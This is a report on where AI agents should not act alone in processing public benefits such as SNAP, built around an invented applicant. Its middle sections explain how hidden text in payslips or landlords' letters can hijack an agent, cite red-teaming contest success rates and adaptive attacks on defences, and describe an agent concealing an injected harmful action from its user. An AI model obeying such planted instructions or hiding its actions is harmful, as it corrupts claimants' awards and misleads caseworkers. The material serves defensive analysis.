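# Where AI agents should not act alone in delivering public benefits

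## How a benefit claim is processed and what an AI agent can do in it

Public benefits are the money, food and health cover that governments provide to people who meet certain legal conditions, such as having a low income, having a disability or losing a job. The agency that runs a benefit takes in applications, checks them against evidence, works out an amount and pays it. It later reviews the case and may reduce the payment, stop it or ask for some of it back. Software has done parts of this work for decades. An AI agent is a newer kind of system, built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots), that plans a series of steps and carries them out through software tools. It can change a case record or order a payment as well as write about one. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) describes such systems as carrying out workflows from end to end.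 An agency that uses one must decide which steps the agent may finish by itself and which must wait for a person.

What an AI agent can do in a benefit claim depends on what each step does to the person claiming. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which many Americans still call food stamps, is a useful example because its rules are public and full of deadlines, and because several states are already adding AI to it. About 36 million people receive SNAP, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. States run the programme under rules that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees.

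### One household's claim

Rosa, an invented applicant, works changing shifts in a warehouse and has two children. Her state has 30 days to decide on her application and get money onto a card, or seven days if she qualifies for expedited processing, according to USDA's *SNAP* (2024), a guide for state agencies on processing claims on time. So the first step that affects her is deciding which deadline applies. If the agency fails to spot that she belongs on the seven-day track, she may wait about three weeks longer for food money, even though nobody has denied her application.

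An eligibility worker then interviews Rosa. Under USDA's toolkit for these interviews, the worker fills gaps in the application, screens the family for exemptions, sorts out inconsistent information and helps them get the proof they need. Afterwards Rosa receives a notice asking for pay stubs and a rent receipt, which she has 10 days to return. A mailed notice takes two to five days to arrive, its wording may confuse her, and it may ask for the wrong documents if the interview was poor. If she returns nothing usable, the agency may deny her claim on procedural grounds even though her income would have qualified her. An AI agent permitted only to request documents could therefore still cause an eligible family to be denied benefits.

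If the papers arrive, the agency then approves or denies the claim. A favourable action leaves the claimant no worse off, and can be an approval, a renewal, an increase or a correction in her favour. An adverse action leaves her worse off, and can be a denial, reduction, suspension, termination, debt or penalty. The agency approves Rosa for $520 a month (an invented figure). The distinction is not always clear, since an approval for $100 a month too little looks favourable but still costs her $1,200 a year.

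The agency then deposits the money in an electronic account, and Rosa spends it with a card. The actions that change her position at this step are releasing the payment and changing the account or card that receives it.

Her approval lasts for a fixed period. Before it ends, the agency must notify her, she must reapply, and the agency must review her circumstances. If she misses the notice or the office works too slowly, her payments stop even though no one has found her ineligible. An agency that checks only the actions its AI agent takes would overlook this harm, because it comes from a renewal that was not completed.

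In August Rosa works extra shifts and doesn't realise that she has to report the income. A match against her employer's records shows the unreported income, and the agency selects her case for a fraud check. Being selected doesn't cost her any money yet, but it exposes her to questions, delays and the investigator's conclusions.

The investigator concludes that Rosa should have received $440 that month, so she owes $80. How the debt is classified matters more than its amount. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sorts overpayment debts by whether they were caused by an intentional violation, an unintended error by the household, or a mistake by the agency. Rosa can owe money in all three cases, even when the agency made the mistake, but only the first classification amounts to an accusation of cheating.

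Finally, the agency decides that her new wages put her over the income limit and moves to end the benefit. *Notice of adverse action*, a federal rule in the eCFR, generally requires the agency to mail her a notice at least 10 days before the cut takes effect. According to the State of Connecticut's policy manual, her payments continue at the old level if she asks for a hearing within 10 days and her benefit period has not ended. But if she withdraws her request before the hearing, the state turns those continued payments into a debt.

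### Rules, scores and agents

Three kinds of software could have dealt with Rosa's August income. Rule-based automation applies pre-written rules to data and cannot depart from them. If the employer's figure exceeds the reported one by more than a set amount, the software sends a notice, whatever the reason for the gap. A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) explains that agencies use such scores to rank cases for workers' attention. Rosa's irregular shifts might move her up the list before anyone has looked at her file. An AI agent could open the pay stubs, notice that one includes back pay for July, write to Rosa about it and amend the record.

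Rule-based systems already decide benefit cases. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) reported in *'I just wanted to give up'* on the computer systems that determine who gets Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Marie Noon, who lives in Michigan, lost her cover in 2025 because of an error in the state's system, although she was eligible. She disputed the decision for months before the state reversed it.

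The best-known welfare failures also came from this older software. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran on fixed rules, and risk scores played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS began checking unemployment claims for fraud in 2013. Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* reports that MiDAS flagged any discrepancy in the data as fraud, however minor, and gave the claimant 10 days to respond. It also averaged people's income instead of looking at individual paychecks, which created some of the discrepancies it flagged. Within two years, more than 40,000 people faced charges of misrepresentation. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud.

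None of these systems was an agent, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. But much of what went wrong in MiDAS had little to do with the technique it used. The software applied one bad assumption about income to every case at once, whereas a careless clerk would have affected only one caseload. It could also issue accusations faster than staff could investigate them. And the agency no longer had to prove that a person had cheated, because the person had 10 days to prove that the computer was wrong. An agent with the power to send notices could cause all of the same problems.

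An agent adds open-ended judgement. That might well help Rosa, since the rule-writers may not have thought about back pay, but it also makes mistakes harder to trace. In Arkansas, the advocate Kevin De Liban successfully sued over an algorithm that set home-care hours for Medicaid patients. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that for the first year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked, and that De Liban eventually worked it out alone. Unlike that algorithm, a language model has no formula that a determined outsider could work out, and it may treat two nearly identical files differently because of how somebody worded a letter.

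Agents also have to read untrusted text, meaning anything the agency did not write, such as claimants' documents, emails and web pages. Rule-based software takes a number from a field, while an agent reads a landlord's whole letter and may follow a sentence in it as an instruction. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

### Why states want AI in the process

States were struggling with SNAP well before the current rush. In February 2024, USDA wrote to warn 44 governors that their states were slipping on key benchmarks, according to Route Fifty's *AI could help clear food stamp backlogs plaguing some states* (2024). The official timeliness rates somewhat overstate the states' performance because they leave out overdue applications that are still pending.

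The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law of July 2025, expands work requirements, which gives the same staff more to check. It also cuts the federal share of SNAP's administrative costs from 50% to 25% starting in fiscal 2027, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026). If total costs stay level, a state's own bill for running the programme rises by half. Such changes can go badly even without AI. ProPublica found that more than 400,000 people in Arizona, nearly 47% of the state's participants, lost SNAP after July 2025 while an underfunded agency put the law's changes into effect.

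The strongest push, though, comes from the payment error rate. The federal government used to pay the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the new law, states with error rates of 6% or more must pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost, in most cases from October 2027. Feeding America, a network of food banks, lists the thresholds as 6%, 8% and 10%, with a delay for states above roughly 13%. A state that issues $1 billion a year in benefits would pay nothing at a rate of 5.9% and $150 million at 10.5%. USDA (2026) announced a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, or $10.1 billion. Blake cites a Brookings Institution count that 35 states could have to pay based on their 2025 rates.

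The payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together. It does not measure fraud, and USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* describes the errors as largely unintentional. Reviewers sample about 1,000 cases a year in each state, recalculate what each household should have received, and weight the errors by dollar amount. Federal policy tolerates discrepancies of up to $58 a month, according to *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), a guide from APHSA, an association of human services agencies. Rosa's $80 overpayment would therefore count if her case were sampled.

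A wrongful denial would not count towards the payment error rate. This is a serious flaw, because a state can lower its rate by demanding more proof and turning away households whose circumstances are complicated. Software that an agency tunes to lower the rate may have the same effect. *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP*, by Code for America, a nonprofit that builds technology for government, warns that attempts to reduce errors can increase backlogs and procedural denials, and advises states to watch for both.

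### What agencies had in use by late 2026

States are spending millions of dollars on what Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls "untested AI systems". The effect on a claimant depends on whether a system advises a worker, prepares a case for a worker, or decides the claim itself.

The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant prepares cases for a human decision, using AI on Google's Vertex AI platform and rule-based indicators. It reads a case before approval and flags possible errors for an eligibility specialist, who remains responsible for the decision, a department spokesperson said. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had read 17,500 cases in three months. Accounts differ on how many of those cases the $150,000 of potential errors covers. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions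 use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) ties the sum to about 1,500 cases, or $100 each, while Blake's article ties it to all 17,500, or less than $9 each. Neither figure is very informative without knowing how often the tool flags a correct case, which officials have not disclosed. Knezek also said that the tool helps staff target the cases "most likely for fraud", but the error rate does not measure fraud.

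Nevada bought software from the analytics company SAS that scores the risk of error in the state's benefit determinations every month. Staff start with the cases where an error is most likely and most expensive, so this system too prepares work for people. In a statement announcing the contract, SAS said that caseworkers had identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months of results. This is the vendor's own figure, and there is no matching one for underpayments. Nevada has said that the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. SAS expects the model to get better at telling honest mistakes from deliberate fraud, the distinction that would also decide how the state labels Rosa's debt. West Virginia has paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027.

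Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are piloting a more modest tool, the SNAP Policy Navigator, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model. It answers caseworkers' questions about the rules, such as how a change in income affects benefits, and cites its sources. The tool gives advice, and GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) reported that, according to Code for America's Jana Rhyu, the decision stays with the user. The partners also plan tools to review eligibility documents and draft letters to recipients, which would move from advising to preparing. Yoo and colleagues note that Maryland has contracted with Anthropic for an assistant that will help caseworkers verify documents, more than 150,000 of which staff process by hand each month.

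Officials say none of these American systems makes the final decision on a claim. But a flag can still determine the outcome in practice if a specialist with a long queue accepts it without opening the file.

Only the United Arab Emirates has announced that it wants agents to make decisions. Its government plans to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, for what its prime minister called "autonomous execution and decision-making" in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. It will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the technology. The cabinet has since approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, the Dubai Media Office reported. The announcements describe a plan that names no welfare benefit, and they include no results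 yet from agents handling claims.

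## Reading claimants' documents: the risk of hidden instructions

Instructions hidden in a claimant's documents can change what an AI agent does, an attack called prompt injection. It works because language models cannot reliably tell the agency's instructions from the words in a letter. A clerk who finds a sentence in a landlord's letter addressed to whoever is processing the claim will probably think it strange and move on.

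### Why a model mistakes documents for instructions

Older software had a similar weakness. People could type database commands into the name box of a web form, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this by sending the typed text to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot run the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent fix.

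A language model receives one stretch of text, called a prompt, and repeatedly predicts what comes next. The agency's rules, Rosa's case record and the contents of her payslip are all in the same prompt. Developers can put labels around the payslip and train the model to give labelled text less weight. But the labels are also text in the prompt, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in the payslip. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. OpenAI has also conceded that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

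Hidden instructions are harder to guard against in benefits paperwork because honest letters are full of requests. Rosa might be moving house and ask the agency to send her notices to her sister's address in the meantime. An agent that ignored every request in a document couldn't help her. The agency therefore wants the agent to pick out the requests that deserve a response, which means an attacker only has to write a request that appears to deserve one.

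### How a payslip could change a case

Suppose Rosa's state lets an agent read her pay stubs, record her income and tell a worker when the file is ready. She uploads a PDF. Software extracts its text, possibly including text a person would miss, such as white letters on a white background. The agent's program pastes that text into the prompt alongside the agency's instructions and Rosa's record. The model then writes its next step, usually a tool call, which is a line of structured text specifying an action such as "set monthly income to $1,900". The program carries out the call using the agent's own login. At the end, the model writes the worker a short summary of what it did.

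A planted sentence reaches the model when the program pastes in the PDF's text, and it causes harm when the model calls a tool. It might lead the model to record $1,400, to mark the stub as verified without checking it against the employer's figures, or to skip the request for a missing stub. Because this requires no stolen password or server break-in, the change appears in the log as a routine update by an authorised agent.

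Security researchers call this indirect injection, because the attacker writes something the system will later read instead of addressing the system directly. In direct injection, the attacker types to the system, as a claimant could in an agency's chat window. The agency can at least tie a chat message to the account that sent it, but several people may handle a document before it reaches the file, and the claimant may not have written any of it.

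The claimant is therefore only one of the possible attackers. A landlord confirming the rent might want the agency to record a higher figure. An employer that pays some wages off the books has a reason to want its verification letters accepted without questions. An intermediary who fills in applications for a fee may handle hundreds of claims, and does better business if they go through quickly. The claimant may not know about any of this and may even be harmed by it. If an auditor later found hidden text in the landlord's letter, Rosa could be accused of an intentional violation over a sentence she never saw.

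### How often attacks succeed

In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, an early and widely used test of whether agents follow hidden instructions. They gave agents 97 everyday tasks, in settings such as email and online banking, and planted instructions in the material the agents had to read. Across 629 test cases, software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo is now mostly of historical interest, because its standard attacks are a fixed list and developers can tune a defence to stop those specific attacks.

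Attackers who can adapt are harder to stop. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. An attempt succeeded if it made the agent break a stated policy, for instance by opening another patient's medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and participants got every model to break a policy on every type of task.

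Indirect attacks in that contest succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A session could include several attempts, so these are not the odds that a single letter would succeed. The comparison is also rough because participants chose their own targets. Still, instructions hidden in claimants' documents are probably a greater risk to an agency than what claimants type into its chatbot.

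*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, with a stricter standard for success. An attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. The UK and US government AI institutes took part, along with several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and success rates ran from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind because participants, unlike a landlord, could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which tool call to trigger. Even so, Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, failed in 13 of 37 scenarios.

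Newer models have improved a lot. Gray Swan has built a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from its contests, covering harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, give results on it. Anthropic also reports a harsher test, in which an automated attacker trained on the same 40 coding tasks it later attacked.

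| Model | Test | Tries per scenario | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Trained attacker, coding | 200 | 56.87% of attempts | Anthropic |
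| Claude Fable 5.1 with injection filter | Trained attacker, coding | 200 | 12.80% of attempts | Anthropic |

The benchmark's rate for 15 tries is the chance that at least one try works. The two companies ran their models with different protections switched on, so the gap between 1.0% and 8.5% is only a rough guide to which model is safer.

The jump from 1.0% to 56.87% for the same product came from requests handled by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's service passes requests to that model when they trigger a filter for cybersecurity topics. Every successful attack behind the 56.87% went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. Payslips should rarely trigger a cybersecurity filter, so the figure overstates the risk for a benefits office. An agency should still ask its supplier which model answers when a filter is triggered,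 because it may not be the model whose scores the agency read before signing the contract.

Good scores can quickly become outdated. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, let through 2.0% of attacks within 15 tries and none in 129 browser scenarios, and took this as a sign that browser-based injection might be close to solved. Anthropic's September card lists a rate of 4.8% for the same model on the Gray Swan test. By then the company was reporting on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. It had also begun counting answers from fallback models, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise.

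Buying a newer model doesn't remove the risk either. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs across the models it covered, as judged by another language model. They succeeded in 26.3% of runs against OpenAI's GPT-5, but only 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. These models are older than the ones in the September cards, but a government office on a long contract may well be running an older model.

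### Training and filters

Developers' first defence is to train the model on attacks. An automated attacker writes injections, and training rewards the model for sticking to the original task. OpenAI does this with a system called GPT-Red, and in its own tests the share of indirect attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The agency doesn't have to build anything extra, and the agent keeps all its abilities. But the training doesn't guarantee that the model will resist an injection unlike those it was trained on.

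Filters are the second defence. One kind scans each document before the model acts on it, and another checks each action before the software carries it out. Anthropic's auto mode combines both. In 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts at each, 2.64% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic's testers had written the attacks against an earlier model and did not rework them to get past auto mode.

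*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The basic method is a loop in which a program generates an attack, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to generate a better attack. Some of the 12 defences guard against jailbreaks, where the user tries to get forbidden content out of a chatbot, but most guard against injection.

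Two of the defences against injection relied on prompting. One marked which text to trust, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted document. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. In a contest with over 500 participants, human attackers beat every defence they faced.

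These attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests they could see the filter's confidence score after each try. A landlord has neither advantage, but an organised fraud ring might come closer, since anyone can download some of these filters and practise on them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop low-effort attacks. That seems right for a benefits office, where many of the attacks would probably be of that kind.

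However, filters can also delay genuine welfare claims. Many of the attacks that got through looked like ordinary notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag harmless letters. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, it would hold up about 10,000 people's papers in every million, and some of those people would be on a seven-day deadline for food money.

### Separating reading from acting

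A sturdier approach assumes that the model reading a letter will sometimes follow hidden instructions, and gives that model no tools to carry them out. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes such a system, called CaMeL. For Rosa's claim, it would work roughly like this. One model receives only the agency's request to update the household's income from the new pay stubs. It writes a short program that fetches the stubs, extracts the gross pay and dates, compares them with the employer's records and saves the result. A second model, which has no tools, reads the stubs and fills in the values. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against written rules. A rule might, for example, bar an account number found in a letter from reaching the payment record.

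CaMeL guarantees that text in a pay stub cannot add steps to the program. Conventional code enforces this guarantee, so cleverer wording does not weaken it, though it might weaken a defense that relies on training or a filter.

But the second model can still output the wrong number. If hidden text leads it to read $1,900 as $1,400, the program will carry $1,400 through every step and Rosa's benefit will be too high. Such an error matters more here than in many office tasks because the income figure largely decides the outcome of a claim. An agency would still need to check the figure against a source that the document's author doesn't control, such as wage records. Someone who wants the agency to believe $1,400 can also forge the stub, as people could long before language models existed, and separation reduces injection to something close to that old problem. Unlike a forged stub, though,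 a stub with hidden text can show $1,900 to a person while the software reads $1,400.

CaMeL also completed fewer of AgentDojo's tasks than an agent without such protection (77% against 84%), and somebody has to write and maintain its rules. For welfare, I expect the loss of flexibility to be a bigger drawback.

 

An agent was appealing because it might find July's back pay on an August pay stub and write to Rosa about it. Under CaMeL, the first model writes a program of steps before any model reads the stub, so the letter goes out only if that program already provides for back pay.

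*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes simpler arrangements. In one, a separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a fixed kind of answer, such as a number or a yes or no. A landlord's letter then cannot affect how the software reads the pay stubs. In another, the agent fixes its list of actions before opening any document. Both give up the same flexibility as CaMeL, but the agency loses little by this in a routine job like reading a rent receipt.

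### Limiting what one agent can combine

Agencies can also limit the damage by limiting the agent's powers. David C relays a rule of thumb from an online exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more power than that person. Rosa can submit a payslip and ask about her claim, but she can't mark the payslip as verified, so an agent reading it shouldn't be able to either. Her landlord can state the rent but do nothing else to her case, so an agent reading the landlord's statement should be equally limited.

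Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) similarly advises that an agent working without supervision be allowed to do only two of three things at once: read untrusted text, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change records or send messages outside. An agent that finishes a benefit claim by itself needs all three, because it reads the letter, opens the case file and changes the award. The agency therefore has to divide the work or have a person supervise the agent.

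These limits cap the harm from an injection but do not prevent it. An agent that can read the letter and the file but change neither can still write a misleading note to the worker who makes the decision. The limits also add handovers between components and more waiting for staff, who are already short of time.

### From success rates to hijacked claims

Suppose that an agency's agents read 1,000,000 documents, that 0.1% of them contain hidden instructions, and that these instructions work 1% of the time. Then 1,000 documents carry an attack and 10 cases are hijacked. Maryland's staff would reach a million documents in about seven months, since they process more than 150,000 by hand each month, according to Yoo and colleagues.

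The 0.1% above is invented, and the 1% attack success rate could be much too high or much too low. The agency would have one hijacked case if attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, as they did against Fable 5.1 on a single try, and 196 if they succeeded 19.6% of the time, the average in *INFUSE*.

Ten hijacked cases in a million is only an average, so an office that could tolerate ten more mistakes might still face many more. If each attack succeeded or failed independently, the total would almost always fall between 3 and 20. But if one intermediary prepared all 1,000 documents and put the same sentence in each, and that sentence would work either every time or never, the risk would be different. The average would still be 10, but there would be a 99% chance of no hijacked cases and a 1% chance of 1,000.

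Attackers can also raise their average success rate by learning which wordings work. An intermediary with 1,000 clients could try a new wording on each client until one worked, then reuse it. At a 1% success rate, finding that wording would take about 100 clients, leaving about 900. If it then worked every time, about 900 claims would be hijacked, compared with 10 if the success rate had stayed at 1%. If it worked half the time, about 450 would be hijacked.

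The figure of one half is based on a test by Dziemian and colleagues. They reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models where those attacks had first worked, and at least half worked again. A single participant in their study also produced a family of near-identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Anthropic makes the same point about email, where an attacker can send one message to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its instructions.

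A second model may well miss an attack that got past the first, because attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also beat each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. If attackers reuse a passage, the agency can use software to search a month's uploads for the same odd text in unrelated claims. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker who is still refining the wording will probably cause some.

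### How far this applies to welfare

None of these experiments took place in a benefits office. The tool-using agents in the 2026 contest worked in areas such as shopping, healthcare and finance, and the harshest of Anthropic's tests involved writing code. David C says attacks on systems using generative AI are regularly reported, but it is unclear whether anyone has used one against a benefits agency. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because a successful attack can leave behind a file that looks normal.

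Hidden instructions may succeed less often in welfare than they did in the contests. A contestant saw the agent's response within moments, while an intermediary may wait 30 days for a decision and then not know whether the hidden sentence affected it. Outsiders also don't know which tools the agent has, and they may be submitting evidence of a crime under their own names. But agencies use standard forms and handle many similar claims, so a wording that worked once could be tried again many times.

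An attacker's potential gain also depends on what the system can do. Michigan's assistant flags possible errors for a specialist and does not decide claims, so a hidden sentence could at most suppress or distort a flag. An attacker could gain much more from an agent that updates claimants' income records by itself.

How well a human decision-maker can guard against hidden instructions depends on what that person sees. In one of the contest scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An injected message gets the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, attackers triggered the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in just over half of those the final message also passed the test for concealment. Dziemian and colleagues note that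 users can often open a full log of the agent's actions, but that such logs are too long and complicated to check effectively.

A benefits worker who reads only the agent's summary is in the same position as that user. It would help to show the worker the original payslip next to the figure the agent wants to save, with both taken directly from the case system rather than from the agent's summary. If the payslip shows $1,900 and the figure to be saved is $1,400, the worker might notice the mismatch, though a tired reviewer may miss it. The comparison won't reveal a step the agent skipped, such as requesting a missing payslip. To catch that, the agency needs ordinary software that checks each file against a list of what it should contain.

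## Deciding who qualifies and for how much

Even if nobody has hidden anything in Rosa's pay stubs, the agency still has to decide whether she qualifies and for how much. Software suits some parts of that decision much better than others.

Copying facts from an applicant's documents and applying fixed rules to them are both fairly mechanical. SNAP, for example, deducts 20% of earned income, subtracts other allowances, and lowers the maximum benefit by 30 cents for every dollar that remains. Two competent clerks who start with the same figures should calculate the same benefit.

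But suppose Rosa's brother has been sleeping on her sofa. SNAP generally treats people who live together and share their food as one household, so her benefit may depend on whether he eats with the family. Rosa, her brother and the landlord may each describe this differently, and someone has to decide whom to believe. Some rules also give the agency discretion, the legal power to weigh circumstances instead of following a fixed rule. If a claimant misses required work hours because a car broke down, a caseworker decides whether that was a good enough reason.

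These decisions are all recorded as values in fields on a screen. An entry such as "Household size: 3" looks like something a clerk copied from a form, even if someone had to decide whether a person sleeping on the sofa counts as part of the household.

### Letting a model read and code calculate

One sensible design uses the language model only to read pay stubs and letters and fill in a fixed set of fields. Conventional code, tested on cases with known answers, then calculates the benefit from those fields. The same fields always produce the same amount, and an auditor can rerun the calculation years later.

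Correct code will also produce a wrong amount if its input is wrong. Suppose Rosa's August pay stub includes $300 of back pay for July, and the model counts it as part of her normal monthly income. The 20% deduction leaves $240, and 30% of that is $72, so she loses $72 a month in benefits (more if she gets a deduction for high rent). The code would still pass every test. It also can't use a fact that has no field. A mistake in the code itself affects everyone, as happened when MiDAS averaged people's incomes.

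Someone first has to turn the law into code. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, gave part of that job to a language model, which encoded California's food-benefit regulations as formal rules. They then reconstructed the facts of each case and the agency's explanation to the claimant from 50 decisions in the state's public register of appeal hearings. A solver, software that tests whether statements can all be true together, compared each explanation with the rules. Where they conflicted, it returned the smallest set of conflicting clauses. It found legal violations in explanations that can look reasonable or complete to a human reader.

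An explanation that conflicts with the rules doesn't justify the decision, though the decision may still be right. An explanation can also satisfy every rule but be based on the wrong income figure. These 50 cases came from people who had appealed, so they don't show how common bad explanations are. An agency could still run a check like this before mailing a denial, when a faulty explanation is easy to fix.

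### How accurate are the models?

There is little evidence on how accurately language models handle real benefit files. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) calls generative AI's effectiveness at finding payment errors "largely unproven".

General tests give some evidence about one weakness, which is guessing. Of the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of a reply such as "I don't know". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, puts this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, puts it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

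These rates leave out every question the model got right, so they aren't overall error rates. A model that answered 80% of questions correctly and guessed wrong on 59% of the rest would be wrong about 12% of the time. The test also concerns facts the model doesn't know, whereas an agent doing casework has the pay stub and the policy manual in its prompt. So 59% is not the chance that Astra would invent Rosa's income.

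The figures are more relevant to gaps in a file, such as a missing pay stub or a scan that cuts off the hours. In these cases, the agent should leave the field empty and ask. The gap between 4% and 59% suggests that capable models differ a lot in whether they refrain from guessing. An agency could test a model fairly cheaply by removing a page from each of a few hundred old files and counting how often the model fills in the missing field anyway.

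### A simulation of AI-assisted review

Chohlas-Wood's November 2026 study compares ways to choose which SNAP cases get a second check by an experienced worker before the first payment goes out, since states can't afford to check every case. A risk score can rank the cases, but the reviewer must then search each one for an error that may not exist. An AI system could instead flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. In a combined approach, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

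The simulation used federal quality control records for fiscal 2024, in which auditors had already identified the errors. It covered the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C. Of these, 27 started at or above the 6% error rate at which states must begin sharing benefit costs. Combined review brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where combined review and risk scores alone both brought the rate below 6%, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much in review labour.

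In this study, Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that 80% of its flags would be right. No language model read any of the files. Checking a flag took five minutes and fixed a real error 80% of the time. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, took ten minutes and worked half the time.

These assumptions explain much of the sevenfold gap. A reviewer working through flags would fix about 7.7 errors an hour (12 flags, of which 80% are real and 80% of those get corrected). A reviewer making ordinary checks would fix three an hour even if every case checked had an error. The ten minutes assumed for each ordinary check may also be too long, since experienced workers in one state cited in the study checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time,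 the combination remained cheaper than risk scores alone in most places, which makes the direction of the result more believable than its size.

AI flags also can't reveal a job that Rosa never mentioned, because it leaves no trace in her documents. In Massachusetts, the error rate was still above 6% after AI review had found every error it could detect. AI flags alone could bring between 14 and all 27 of the jurisdictions below the threshold, depending on which kinds of error Chohlas-Wood assumed the system could detect.

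These records don't capture wrongful denials, the biggest omission for claimants. The simulation also doesn't measure delays or extra requests for documents, and Chohlas-Wood recommends that real trials measure both.

### Australia's aged-care algorithm

Australia has tried separating fact-gathering from calculation nationwide, with people gathering the facts. Older Australians who want government-funded help at home are assessed in person or by phone, which can take up to three hours. The assessor enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which uses an algorithm to sort people into funding levels. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes this algorithm as rules-based.

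The algorithm's result depends on what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and any complicating factors. Assessors had expected to be able to replace that result with a different one. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early government guidance had promised this override. But when the Support at Home programme began on 1 November 2025, the override no longer covered funding levels for ongoing home care.

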